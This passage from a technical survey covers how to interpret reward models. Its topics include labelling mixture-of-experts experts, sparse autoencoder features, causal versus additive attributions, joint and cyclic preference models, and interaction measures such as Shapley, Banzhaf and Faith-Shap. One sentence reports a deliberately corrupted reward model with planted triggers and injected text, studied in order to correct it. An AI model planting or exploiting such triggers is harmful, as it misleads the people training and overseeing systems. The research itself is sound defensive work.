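where πₖ(x) is the weight of expert k. Expert k contributes πₖ(x)[rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)] to the margin, and the contributions add up exactly. Because the weights vary with the prompt, an expert can matter for legal questions and hardly at all for recipes, which SARM's fixed weights cannot express directly.

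In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to send each prompt to few experts and to make the experts differ. They tested it on Reddit questions from four broad categories but did not give it the category labels during training. Of the 50 prompts with the highest weight for each expert, 84.8% belonged to the expert's main category, compared with 60.8% in a conventional mixture. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

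A label based on those prompts indicates which questions an expert handles, but not which answers it favors. Contribution-Contrast, a method that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Routing Weights*, instead selects the 10 chosen-rejected pairs with the largest value of

πₖ(x) × |rₖ(x, chosen) − rₖ(x, rejected)|.

An expert's contribution to a pair is its weight multiplied by the difference between the scores it gives the two responses. With a weight of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1, the contribution is 0.09. With a weight of 0.01 and a difference of 5, it is 0.05. The expert matters much more on a third pair, where a weight of 0.6 and a difference of 2 give a contribution of 1.2, but ranking by weight alone would put the first pair on top, and ranking by score difference alone would put the second on top. A language model then reads the 10 pairs, along with which response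 the expert favored in each, and summarizes the pattern. One resulting label was "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps."

The researchers compared the three ways of choosing pairs on the same 20-expert model, trained on Reddit data. They averaged the results over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 10% of pairs.

| Pairs ranked by | Expert agrees with full model | Removing expert flips preference | Expert's accuracy | Lead over other experts |
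|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% | 1.2 points |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% | 6.6 points |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 points |

The high agreement is partly a result of the selection rule, since an expert that contributes a lot to the margin will usually agree with the model's overall preference. In a version trained without any pressure for experts to differ, agreement was 99.8% even though the experts were nearly identical. Contribution-Contrast had no advantage on the stricter test of removing an expert. Even on the pairs where an expert contributed most, the model's preference usually stayed the same without it. On a second, more general dataset, removal flipped only 1.3% of preferences.

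Contribution-Contrast did produce better labels than the earlier method, which used routing weights. The researchers asked a language model to apply each label to new pairs and measured how well its judgments correlated with the quantity used to choose the examples. The correlation was 0.42 for Contribution-Contrast and 0.34 for the earlier method on Reddit, and 0.36 and 0.26 on the general dataset. Five human annotators also rated Contribution-Contrast highest, though they judged only five experts per method. Some labels were still redundant, and three of the 20 experts on the general dataset received the same one, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

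### Whether the labels are right

The same test gave much lower correlations for SARM, 0.16 on Reddit and 0.06 on the general dataset. These results come from single runs in which the researchers retrained SARM on their own data, so they don't measure the quality of the original labels. Still, they show that an exact sum can come with labels that predict very little.

In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and people rated how relevant 500 reward-model features were to safety, and their ratings were identical for over 80% of the features, so using a language model to read the examples may not be the main problem. But both read the same example texts, and could have made the same mistake if those texts had something besides safety in common.

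*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts, and the high-reward ones are also longer. A feature that distinguishes the two groups might seem to represent good reasoning when it responds only to whether the solution is complete.

Edited pairs can help determine how to label a feature. *SteerRM* (2026) finds formatting features by comparing responses written in different formats, then suppresses those features in existing reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to determine which direction of a feature corresponds to longer responses. Both methods require someone to name an attribute first, so they give up part of the reason for looking inside the model, which is to find attributes no one has thought to name.

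### Features that split

Even a correctly labeled feature may cover only part of a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. If punctuation contributes 1.2 points to a margin, each fragment might contribute 0.4, and a developer who inspects only features that contribute at least 0.5 would miss all three. The web-address features in the forum study look like fragments of this kind.

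In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one is active instead. For example, a "harmful advice" feature might be inactive for a response about hacking because a "hacking" feature is active in its place. The response would then get no penalty under "harmful advice", and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had not treated it as harmful. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by applying a penalty when similar features are active together.

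The features an autoencoder learns can also depend on the random starting point of its training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders repeatedly and found that many features did not reappear. The features that did reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. A developer can therefore train several autoencoders and give more weight to credits that recur across them.

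### An exact sum need not be a causal account

A reward model's score also splits exactly into amounts added by each of its layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these amounts to the effect of replacing a component's activations on the preferred response with its activations on the rejected one. The two measures ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another, so the exact sum did not identify the components that matter causally.

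On a helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer had the largest share of the score, 5.60 points, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing those of a first-layer component changed the score by 30.31 points. The first-layer result makes sense because every later layer builds on the first, while a component's share counts only what it adds directly to the final output. The last-layer result is harder to explain, since no later layer could compensate for the change. The component may have contributed about equally to both responses, or the replacement may have missed the final token, from which the model computes the score. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the size of the disagreement between the two measures is uncertain.

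In SARM, setting a feature to zero just before the linear layer changes the score by exactly the feature's weight times its activation. But no edit to the text does only that. Deleting a sentence changes many features at once, and because the encoder keeps only the strongest features, when one drops out another can take its place. Testing whether an attribute of the text drives the score therefore still requires rewriting the text and rescoring it.

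Experiments that suppress selected features also need a comparison with random ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports this comparison for a deliberately corrupted reward model. Intervening on the selected features corrected errors caused by planted triggers and injected text better than intervening on 200 random features. For errors caused by paraphrasing, the random features worked about as well, so correcting them is not evidence that the selected features caused them.

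## Reward models that compare the two responses jointly

Before explaining cross-response interactions, one has to know whether the reward model has any. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences don't depend on such interactions. Some designs drop this assumption by feeding both responses to one network. Others encode each response separately but compare the encodings using a more expressive rule than subtraction.

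### Feeding both responses to one network

In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built PairRanker to choose among answers from 11 language models. They argued that good answers often differ only subtly, and that even people struggle to judge one without seeing another. PairRanker joins the prompt and two answers into one sequence, with a marker before each part. Its attention layers let every token draw on every other token, including those in the other answer. The network gives each answer a score, and the first score minus the second is its confidence that the first answer is better.

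That last step looks like the Bradley-Terry margin, but each score now depends on both answers:

m(A, B) = s₁(A, B) − s₂(A, B).

A can have a different score against B than against C, so the four terms that cancel for a separable model need not cancel here.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put all the candidate responses in one sequence and score them in a single run. Their network works from left to right, so each response can draw on earlier responses but not on later ones. If A comes first, the margin is r₁(A) − r₂(A, B), and only B's score can contain a cross-response interaction. With the subscripts 1 and 0 again marking a response with and without its feature, the interaction is

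−[r₂(A₁, B₁) − r₂(A₁, B₀) − r₂(A₀, B₁) + r₂(A₀, B₀)].

If B comes first, any interaction has to come from A's score instead. Neither design guarantees an interaction, since a joint network could learn to score each response as if the other weren't there.

Joint models have not replaced separable ones, partly because they can't score a response on its own. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends joint models for ranking and separable models when each response needs its own score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained one model of each kind from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They train the policy on the separable model's scores but measure win rates with both, which makes it harder for a policy to look good by exploiting one model's flaws. They therefore have two preference functions to explain,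 and an interaction found in one may not exist in the other.

### A cycle that no score can represent

The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* encodes each response separately, but as a list of numbers v instead of a single score. The log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ R v(B),

where R is a fixed antisymmetric matrix, meaning that Rᵀ = −R. In the simplest version, v contains two numbers and R has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so that

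s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign. Longer lists consist of several such pairs of numbers. Each pair adds a term of the same form, with a weight that depends on the prompt. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used three pairs in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* and report that these pairs roughly separated helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness.

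Three responses are enough to show what this model adds. Suppose their lists are

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, since the margins around it would have to add up to zero. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences would give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair, because each response wins as often as it loses.

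The Bradley-Terry model is the special case v = (r, 1), where the formula becomes r(A)·1 − 1·r(B). Comparing this case with the general one shows where interactions come from. If a feature changes A's list from v(A₀) to v(A₁), and another changes B's from v(B₀) to v(B₁), the interaction between the two features is

[v(A₁) − v(A₀)]ᵀ R [v(B₁) − v(B₀)].

When the model gives each response two numbers, the interaction between two features is the signed area of the parallelogram formed by the changes they make to those numbers. In the Bradley-Terry case, every feature changes only the first number, so all changes lie along one line and the area is zero. In the general case, two features interact if their changes lie along different lines.

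To test the model on cyclic preferences, the researchers built four datasets from UltraFeedback, each with a cycle through three of four qualities (honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions). The general preference model predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or about 67%. The result shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, it doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

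Human judgments contain cycles, though it is unclear how many reflect real preferences. To build a benchmark of answers about videos, Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 human comparisons and combined them into a graph with 57,998 links from better to worse answers. They then removed links until no cycles remained, which left 45,036, or 22% fewer. Some of the cycles may just be two annotators disagreeing about the same pair. The researchers treated all of them as noise, so representing cycles can't improve a model's score on their benchmark.

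### Do these models predict preferences better?

The general preference model is more accurate than a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, but its advantage shrinks with a stronger base model. When both were trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons, it scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The general preference model's figures are for the best of four list lengths; the worst gave 80.3% and 91.4%. RewardBench does not test cycles, so a single score per response could in principle have done as well. The longer lists may have made it easier to learn preferences that generalize.

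Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on two base models that can process images and video. Averaging their results separately for benchmarks with two and with four responses per question gives a mixed picture:

| Base model | Responses per question | Separate scoring | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 2 | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 4 | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 | 72.0% | 71.1% |
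| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 | 45.1% | 53.2% |

Joint scoring helped both models choose the best of four responses. For choosing between two, it helped Molmo a great deal but did not help Qwen, which was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks when it scored responses separately. The comparison changes the training as well as the input. The joint models were trained on sets that could contain several responses, with a loss that covers the whole set, while the separate models were trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

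PairRanker's rankings agreed with ChatGPT's more closely than did the rankings from the models that scored answers individually. But ChatGPT produced its rankings by comparing answers two at a time, which may have favored PairRanker because it does the same.

Better predictions also don't necessarily produce a better policy. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares policies trained for three rounds with each kind of model in four settings. In all four, the general preference model led to a raw win rate 0.7 to 4.1 points higher, but a win rate 1.4 to 4.5 points lower after adjusting for answer length. Umer and colleagues later reached an adjusted win rate of 56.5% with an 8-billion-parameter general preference model, compared with 41.9% for a Bradley-Terry model, and with shorter answers. Their training method also keeps any one pair of numbers from dominating and adjusts the weights when one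 starts to, so the gain can't be credited to the preference model alone.

### The argument that separate encoding is a defect

In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) argues that a reward model misses important information when it processes each response alone, because words in one response cannot attend to conflicting words in the other. Part of the evidence is a customer's complaint about a late delivery, with two replies. One says the company has contacted the carrier for "expedited" service, and the other tells the customer to "just wait". Zang calculated how strongly the tokens of the two replies would attend to each other in two reward models. The model that chose the better reply had large negative values for conflicting words such as "expedited" and "wait", while the model that chose the worse one showed no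 clear pattern. This is only one example, and the pattern could be a result of better training rather than the reason for the correct choice.

Zang's remedy, interaction distillation, has three steps:

1. A smaller language model, the teacher, processes both responses together. Its attention weights record how strongly each token draws on every other token, within and across the responses.
2. The reward model processes each response separately, as usual. The training program then uses its internal activations to calculate what its attention weights would have been if the tokens could all have drawn on one another.
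3. An extra term in the loss penalizes differences between these weights and the teacher's.

The resulting model averaged 68.1% accuracy on two benchmarks with six categories in total, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Policies trained with it beat policies trained with the ordinary model in 61% to 66% of comparisons, excluding ties. But most of the gain seems to come from attention within each response. Dropping the within-response part of the extra loss lowered the policy's win rate by 8.3 points and benchmark accuracy by 1.5 points, while dropping the cross-response part lowered them by 2.4 and 0.6 points.

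After training, the reward model no longer uses the teacher and still scores each response without seeing the other. Interaction distillation may change which words affect the score and how words in the same response combine, but the model remains separable, so its margin contains no cross-response interactions.

### Giving credit to pairs of tokens

For models that do contain cross-response interactions, an explanation should be able to give credit to one token from each text. Pref-SHAP can't do this, because it hides a feature in both items at once. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed a method that can. They designed it for models that judge how similar two sentences are. A Siamese encoder uses the same network e to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers:

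f(a, b) = e(a)ᵀ e(b) = Σₖ eₖ(a) eₖ(b).

Here a and b are the numbers that represent the two sentences' tokens. The method begins with a double difference, using a reference input for each sentence, rₐ and r_b, that stands for a text without content:

f(a, b) − f(rₐ, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(rₐ, r_b).

This is the interaction formula from before, with whole texts in place of single features. Anything that depends on only one of the texts cancels. A difference between two values of a function is the integral of its derivative, so the double difference is a double integral of the mixed derivative:

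Σᵢⱼ ∫∫ (∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ) dxᵢ dyⱼ.

Because the network encodes the sentences separately, the mixed derivative is

Σₖ (∂eₖ(x)/∂xᵢ) (∂eₖ(y)/∂yⱼ).

The first factor depends only on the first sentence and the second only on the second. The double integral therefore splits into a product of two single integrals. As in Integrated Gradients, each integral follows a straight line from the reference to the text:

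(Jₐ)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ (rₐ + t(a − rₐ)) dt.

A table of derivatives like this is a Jacobian, and Jₐ is its average along the line, the integrated Jacobian. The credit for a pair of input numbers is

Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rₐ,ᵢ) (Jₐᵀ J_b)ᵢⱼ (bⱼ − r_b,ⱼ).

The model represents each token as hundreds of numbers, so Möller and colleagues add up the credits for all the numbers in each pair of tokens, one from each sentence. A sentence of 6 tokens and one of 8 give a 6-by-8 matrix of 48 credits.

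These credits add up to the double difference. If the reference has zero similarity to every text, the last three terms are zero and the credits add up to the similarity itself. Any gap between the total credit and the model's output is then the error from approximating each integral with a sum over N steps, which provides a check on the calculation.

A natural reference input, such as a row of padding tokens, doesn't have zero similarity to every other input. Möller and colleagues therefore subtracted the padding's encoding from every encoding, which makes the reference's encoding a vector of zeros. They also had to retrain the models and stop scaling encodings to equal length, since a vector of zeros can't be scaled that way. The best adjusted model's rank correlation with a benchmark's similarity ratings was 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the standard version.

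The number of steps needed depends strongly on the layer that receives the credit:

| Model | Layer | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| S-MPNet | Earlier than 7 | 2,500 | Had not begun to converge |
| RoBERTa-based | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 |

Attribution at layers near the output needs fewer steps because less of the network follows them. But each token's activations at those layers also contain information from the rest of its sentence, so credit assigned to the word "good" at layer 9 may partly belong to a "not" before it.

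### What the method found in similarity models

In one example, the model linked "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". At layer 11 of S-MPNet, 38% of the credits were negative, so mismatched words can reduce the similarity. At the output, 95% were positive, and the negative effect of a word like "poorly" was no longer visible. The choice of layer can therefore change the explanation as well as the amount of computation it needs.

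Over 1,000 test examples, the strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring it below 5 points. A short list of top pairs can therefore be badly misleading about an individual comparison, even if it looks adequate on average.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption fits an image. Captions and images have different encoders, but the integrals still separate. The paper uses a black image and padding tokens as references and leaves the models unchanged. The credits still match the double difference apart from numerical error, but they match the similarity only to the extent that the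 references are uninformative.

With OpenAI's CLIP model on one standard dataset, the image patch with the highest credit for an object named in the caption fell inside the box around that object 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the best alternative method. In images with two different objects, the credit between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The credit between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, which means the model often penalized mismatches. These findings are about similarity, though, and a preference model shouldn't be expected to reward two responses for matching.

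### Masking tokens instead of taking derivatives

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain the same kind of model without derivatives. They hide random tokens in the caption and the image, record the similarity, and fit the formula

similarity ≈ constant + Σ (credit of each visible token) + Σ (interaction of each visible pair).

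Each token stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. The fitted interaction between two tokens is a weighted Banzhaf interaction, which averages the usual four-term interaction over random choices of which other tokens are visible. With p = 0.7, most tokens remain and the inputs look more like real ones, while with p = 0.3 the fit depends more on captions and images with most of their tokens hidden.

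Comparing masked captions with masked images takes much less computation when the encoders are separate. After encoding 1,000 masked captions and 1,000 masked images, an explainer can compare every caption with every image, getting a million similarities from 2,000 encodings.

In a test with four objects in a combined image and a caption naming all of them, Baniecki and colleagues measured what share of the total interaction strength had the expected sign, positive between a word and its object and negative elsewhere. Random credits would score 0.25. Ordinary Shapley values, which give credit only to single tokens, scored 0.37. Banzhaf interactions scored 0.81 to 0.85, and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92. But Moeller and colleagues' method did poorly at finding the tokens whose removal changes the similarity most. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it leaves out the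 effects of single tokens and the interactions within the caption and within the image. In another example, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in a caption and a patch of the image that contained the word "dollar", so a false match contributed to the high score.

### Extending the method to the general preference model

The general preference model also encodes its two inputs separately, so the integrated-Jacobian method should carry over. What follows is a derivation, and no published experiment appears to have tried it on a trained preference model. Replacing e(a)ᵀe(b) with v(a)ᵀRv(b) changes only one step. R is constant for a given prompt, so it passes through the derivatives and integrals, and the credit for a pair becomes

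Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rₐ,ᵢ) (Jₐᵀ R J_b)ᵢⱼ (bⱼ − r_b,ⱼ).

Swapping the responses turns the rows into columns and reverses every sign, so the explanation is antisymmetric, as it should be.

Suppose that, relative to the reference, A's two sentences change its list by (2, 1) and (0, 1), and B's two sentences change its list by (1, 0) and (0, 2). The credits are

| | B's first sentence | B's second sentence |
|---|---|---|
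| A's first sentence | −1 | 4 |
| A's second sentence | −1 | 0 |

The total is 2 in A's favor, and most of the positive credit comes from how A's first sentence fares against B's second.

The reference input needs more care than in a similarity model. An empty text can reasonably have zero similarity to every other text, but a preference of zero means a tie, and a row of padding shouldn't tie with a good answer. Subtracting the reference's list from every list would force such ties. In the Bradley-Terry case, v = (r, 1), it would make the second number 0 for every response, so every preference would become zero. The published general preference model also scales each list to Euclidean length 1, which rules out a list of zeros.

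A better solution is to keep the reference terms. If both responses have the same reference r, then s(r, r) = 0 and the double difference rearranges to

s(A, B) = s(A, r) − s(B, r) + Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

The first two terms work like the scores of a separable model, since they measure how each response does against a fixed opponent. Explainers can attribute each of them to one response's tokens with the usual methods. The last term is everything that those scores miss. (Padding that matches each response's length gives two different references when the lengths differ, and then s(rₐ, r_b) has to stay in the formula.)

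In the earlier cycle, take C as the reference. A loses to C by 0.87 and B beats C by 0.87, so the first two terms predict that B beats A by 1.73. In fact A beats B by 0.87, so the interactions must add up to 2.60. This is also the sum of the three preferences around the cycle, and the match is no accident. Rearranging the formula again gives

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ = s(A, B) + s(B, r) + s(r, A).

The total cross-response interaction is the sum of the preferences around the cycle through A, B and the reference. If preferences add up to zero around every cycle, which is Cheng's condition for a set of scores to exist, there are no cross-response interactions. The total also depends on the reference. If B is the reference, the formula gives s(A, B) + 0 + s(B, A) = 0, so a developer who uses the rival response as the baseline will never detect the interaction.

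Banzhaf interactions would extend in the same way. An explainer could encode 1,000 masked versions of each response, then use R to compute a preference for each of the million pairs.

### When one network processes both texts

For PairRanker and similar models, the derivation fails at the step that splits the double integral in two, which Moeller and colleagues point out requires strictly independent encoders. In a joint network, the effect of changing a token in A depends on the tokens in B, so the mixed derivative depends on the position along both lines. The double integral still equals the double difference, but it has to be evaluated over a grid. With 50 steps per text, that means computing second derivatives at 2,500 points instead of first derivatives at 100. The masking shortcut fails for the same reason, and every combination of masked responses needs its own run of the network.

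A joint network's result can also depend on which response comes first, a problem that separate encoders avoid. Language models encode each token's position, and a left-to-right network can use the earlier response when processing the later one, but not the reverse. Jiang, Ren and Lin shuffled the order during training to make PairRanker more consistent, and Yang and colleagues did the same. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that the outputs of joint models remain highly asymmetric even after such shuffling.

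Let F(A, B) be the log-odds that the first response, A, is better. When F isn't antisymmetric, the output splits into a preference and an order effect:

F(A, B) = ½[F(A, B) − F(B, A)] + ½[F(A, B) + F(B, A)].

If F(A, B) = 0.6 and F(B, A) = 0.2, the network favors whichever response comes first. The preference for A is half the difference, 0.2, and the order effect is the average, 0.4. A developer who explained only the first run would be attributing a score of 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from the order.

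Order effects can produce an interaction even when the preference has none. Suppose a network scores each response separately but adds 1 point to the first response whenever both are long. The interaction between A's length and B's length is then 1 in favor of whichever response comes first, and averaging the two orders removes this interaction. PairRanker's default ranking method combines both orders this way, and because the calculation is linear, an explainer can average the attributions and interactions as well. But if a system runs the network in only one order, the order effect helps decide which response wins, and an explanation has to include it.

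## Which interaction measure to use

The interaction between two features can depend on which others are present. Those others form the context, T. The interaction between features i and j in context T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

With 20 features, each pair of features has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 contexts. An interaction measure condenses the pair's interaction values across these contexts into one number. Measures give different results because they differ in how they weight the contexts and how they handle effects that need three or more features.

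### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens put into its general form in 1999, gives every context size the same total weight. For n features it is

Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] Δᵢⱼ(T).

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / 2ⁿ⁻².

Most contexts contain about half of the other features, so these dominate the average.

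The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, puts all the features in a random order and uses as the context those that come before both i and j. The average over all orders is

(2/n) Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| features from n − 1. Small contexts get more weight, because many features rarely come before both members of a pair. If the explanation stops at pairs, each single feature gets v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when added alone.

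Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from an approximation instead. They look for credits that make

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + (credits of the features in S) + (credits of the pairs in S)

as accurate as possible over all sets S. The credits minimize a weighted squared error and must match v exactly when all features are present. Without the pair terms, the same procedure produces ordinary Shapley values. With them, the credit for a pair is

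Σ_T [ 6 (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] Δᵢⱼ(T).

All four measures average the interaction over random contexts, each made by drawing a probability p and then including each of the other features with probability p. They differ only in the distribution of p.

| Measure | How it draws p | What fixes it, besides linearity, symmetry and dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Evenly between 0 and 1 | Recursive rule, starting from Shapley values |
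| Banzhaf interaction index | Always 0.5 | Recursive rule, starting from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | Mostly low, with density 2(1 − p) | Efficiency and interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Mostly near 0.5, with density 6p(1 − p) | Efficiency and best weighted fit |

The weighted Banzhaf interactions that Baniecki and colleagues used for captions and images fit the same pattern, with p fixed at a value such as 0.3 or 0.7.

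For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Many interaction measures satisfy the corresponding four axioms, so singling one out requires a further condition. The Shapley interaction index drops efficiency and adds a recursive rule, which defines the interaction between features i and j as i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. This is useful for comparing two responses because it can measure, for example, how much the credit for A's correctness changes when B gets longer.

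The Banzhaf index follows the same rule but starts from Banzhaf values, which average a single feature's effect over all contexts with equal weight. It is also useful for text because, if an explainer merges two tokens into one word, the word's interaction with a third feature is the sum of the two tokens' interactions with that feature.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap keep efficiency, so their credits for single features and pairs add up to v(all) − v(none). Shapley-Taylor adds the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a function is zero unless three or more features are all present, and the explanation stops at pairs, the pairs share the entire value and single features get nothing. Faith-Shap instead requires the credits to be the best fit to v.

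### Derivatives and groups

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives credit to feature i, and the second divides that credit among all the features. For an input u and a baseline u′, the result for two different features is

Γᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − uᵢ′)(uⱼ − uⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ (∂²f / ∂uᵢ∂uⱼ)(u′ + αβ(u − u′)) dα dβ.

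This measure averages over points on the line from the baseline to the input, rather than over contexts. Each pair appears twice, as the equal entries Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ. The rest of feature i's credit is its main effect, Γᵢᵢ. All the entries add up to f(u) − f(u′), a property called completeness that corresponds to efficiency. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) derives the same formula and extends it to groups of three or more features by applying Integrated Gradients again.

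Integrated Hessians assigns part of an interaction to the features' main effects. For f = u₁u₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the four-term formula and all four averages above give an interaction of 1. Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 for each of the pair's two entries, or 1/2 in total, and a main effect of 1/4 for each feature, although neither feature changes f on its own. The integrated Jacobians described earlier avoid this split by following a separate path for each text.

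The method also fails on networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Before calculating the explanation, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining.

Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separates finding interactions from giving them credit. To find them, it calculates Δᵢⱼ in just two contexts, one with all other features present and one with none, and averages the squares. (It also divides by the size of each feature's change, which is 1 for features that are either present or absent.) It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and gives each group I the credit

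v(I) − v(∅),

the effect of adding the whole group to the baseline. These credits add up to the total if the groups don't overlap and Archipelago has found every interaction between them.

Tsang and colleagues object to using an interaction value as an attribution score at all. Suppose that one sentence of padding lowers a score by 1 point, another also lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 1.5. The interaction is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects, or −1.5 − (−1 − 1) = 0.5. A developer who sees a positive number next to two pieces of padding may think that the padding raises the score. Both numbers are correct, but Archipelago would report the combined effect itself, −1.5.

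### Three features that work only together

Suppose a joint judge favors A by 1 point if A gives a figure, A cites a source for it, and B gives a different figure. If any of the three is missing, the preference is 0. The table shows the credits when the explanation includes no interactions larger than pairs. Integrated Hessians needs a smooth function, so its calculation uses the product u₁u₂u₃.

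| Measure | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all credits | Two cross-response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 |

Any two of the features interact by 1 if the third is present and by 0 if it is absent. For the first four measures, the credit for a pair is therefore the weight the measure gives to the context in which the third feature is present. Shapley-Taylor gives this context a weight of 1/3, because the third feature comes before both of the others in a third of all orders. The other three measures give it 1/2.

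Archipelago would detect all three pairs of features, each with a score of (1² + 0²) / 2 = 1/2. It would then merge them into one group and give the group the full point. This describes the rule best, but the group contains features of both responses, so Archipelago wouldn't give a separate amount for interactions between features of different responses.

Faith-Shap's −1/6 needs some explanation, because neither citing a source nor giving a figure ever hurts A. The three pairs already receive 1.5 points, so the single features must bring the total back down to 1. The result approximates the judge better than Shapley-Taylor does:

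| Features present | Judge | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors over the six sets of one or two features, weighted equally, add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. But someone who reads Faith-Shap's single-feature credits on their own would conclude that the judge penalizes sources.

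The problem gets worse when features also have effects of their own. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that adds 1 for each of three features and a further c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as one might hope. They criticize the Shapley interaction index for giving each pair c/2 and for allowing negative main effects, where a feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus half of each of its interactions. They report this main effect as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Faith-Shap also gives each feature 1 − c/6, so the criticism about negative main effects applies to it too. If c is 12, for example, both give −1 to a feature that adds 1 on its own.

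Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that requires at least two of them. Each participant contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 units to interference. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and each pair +0.1, as if the pairs worked well together. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, much closer to the actual 1 and −0.1.

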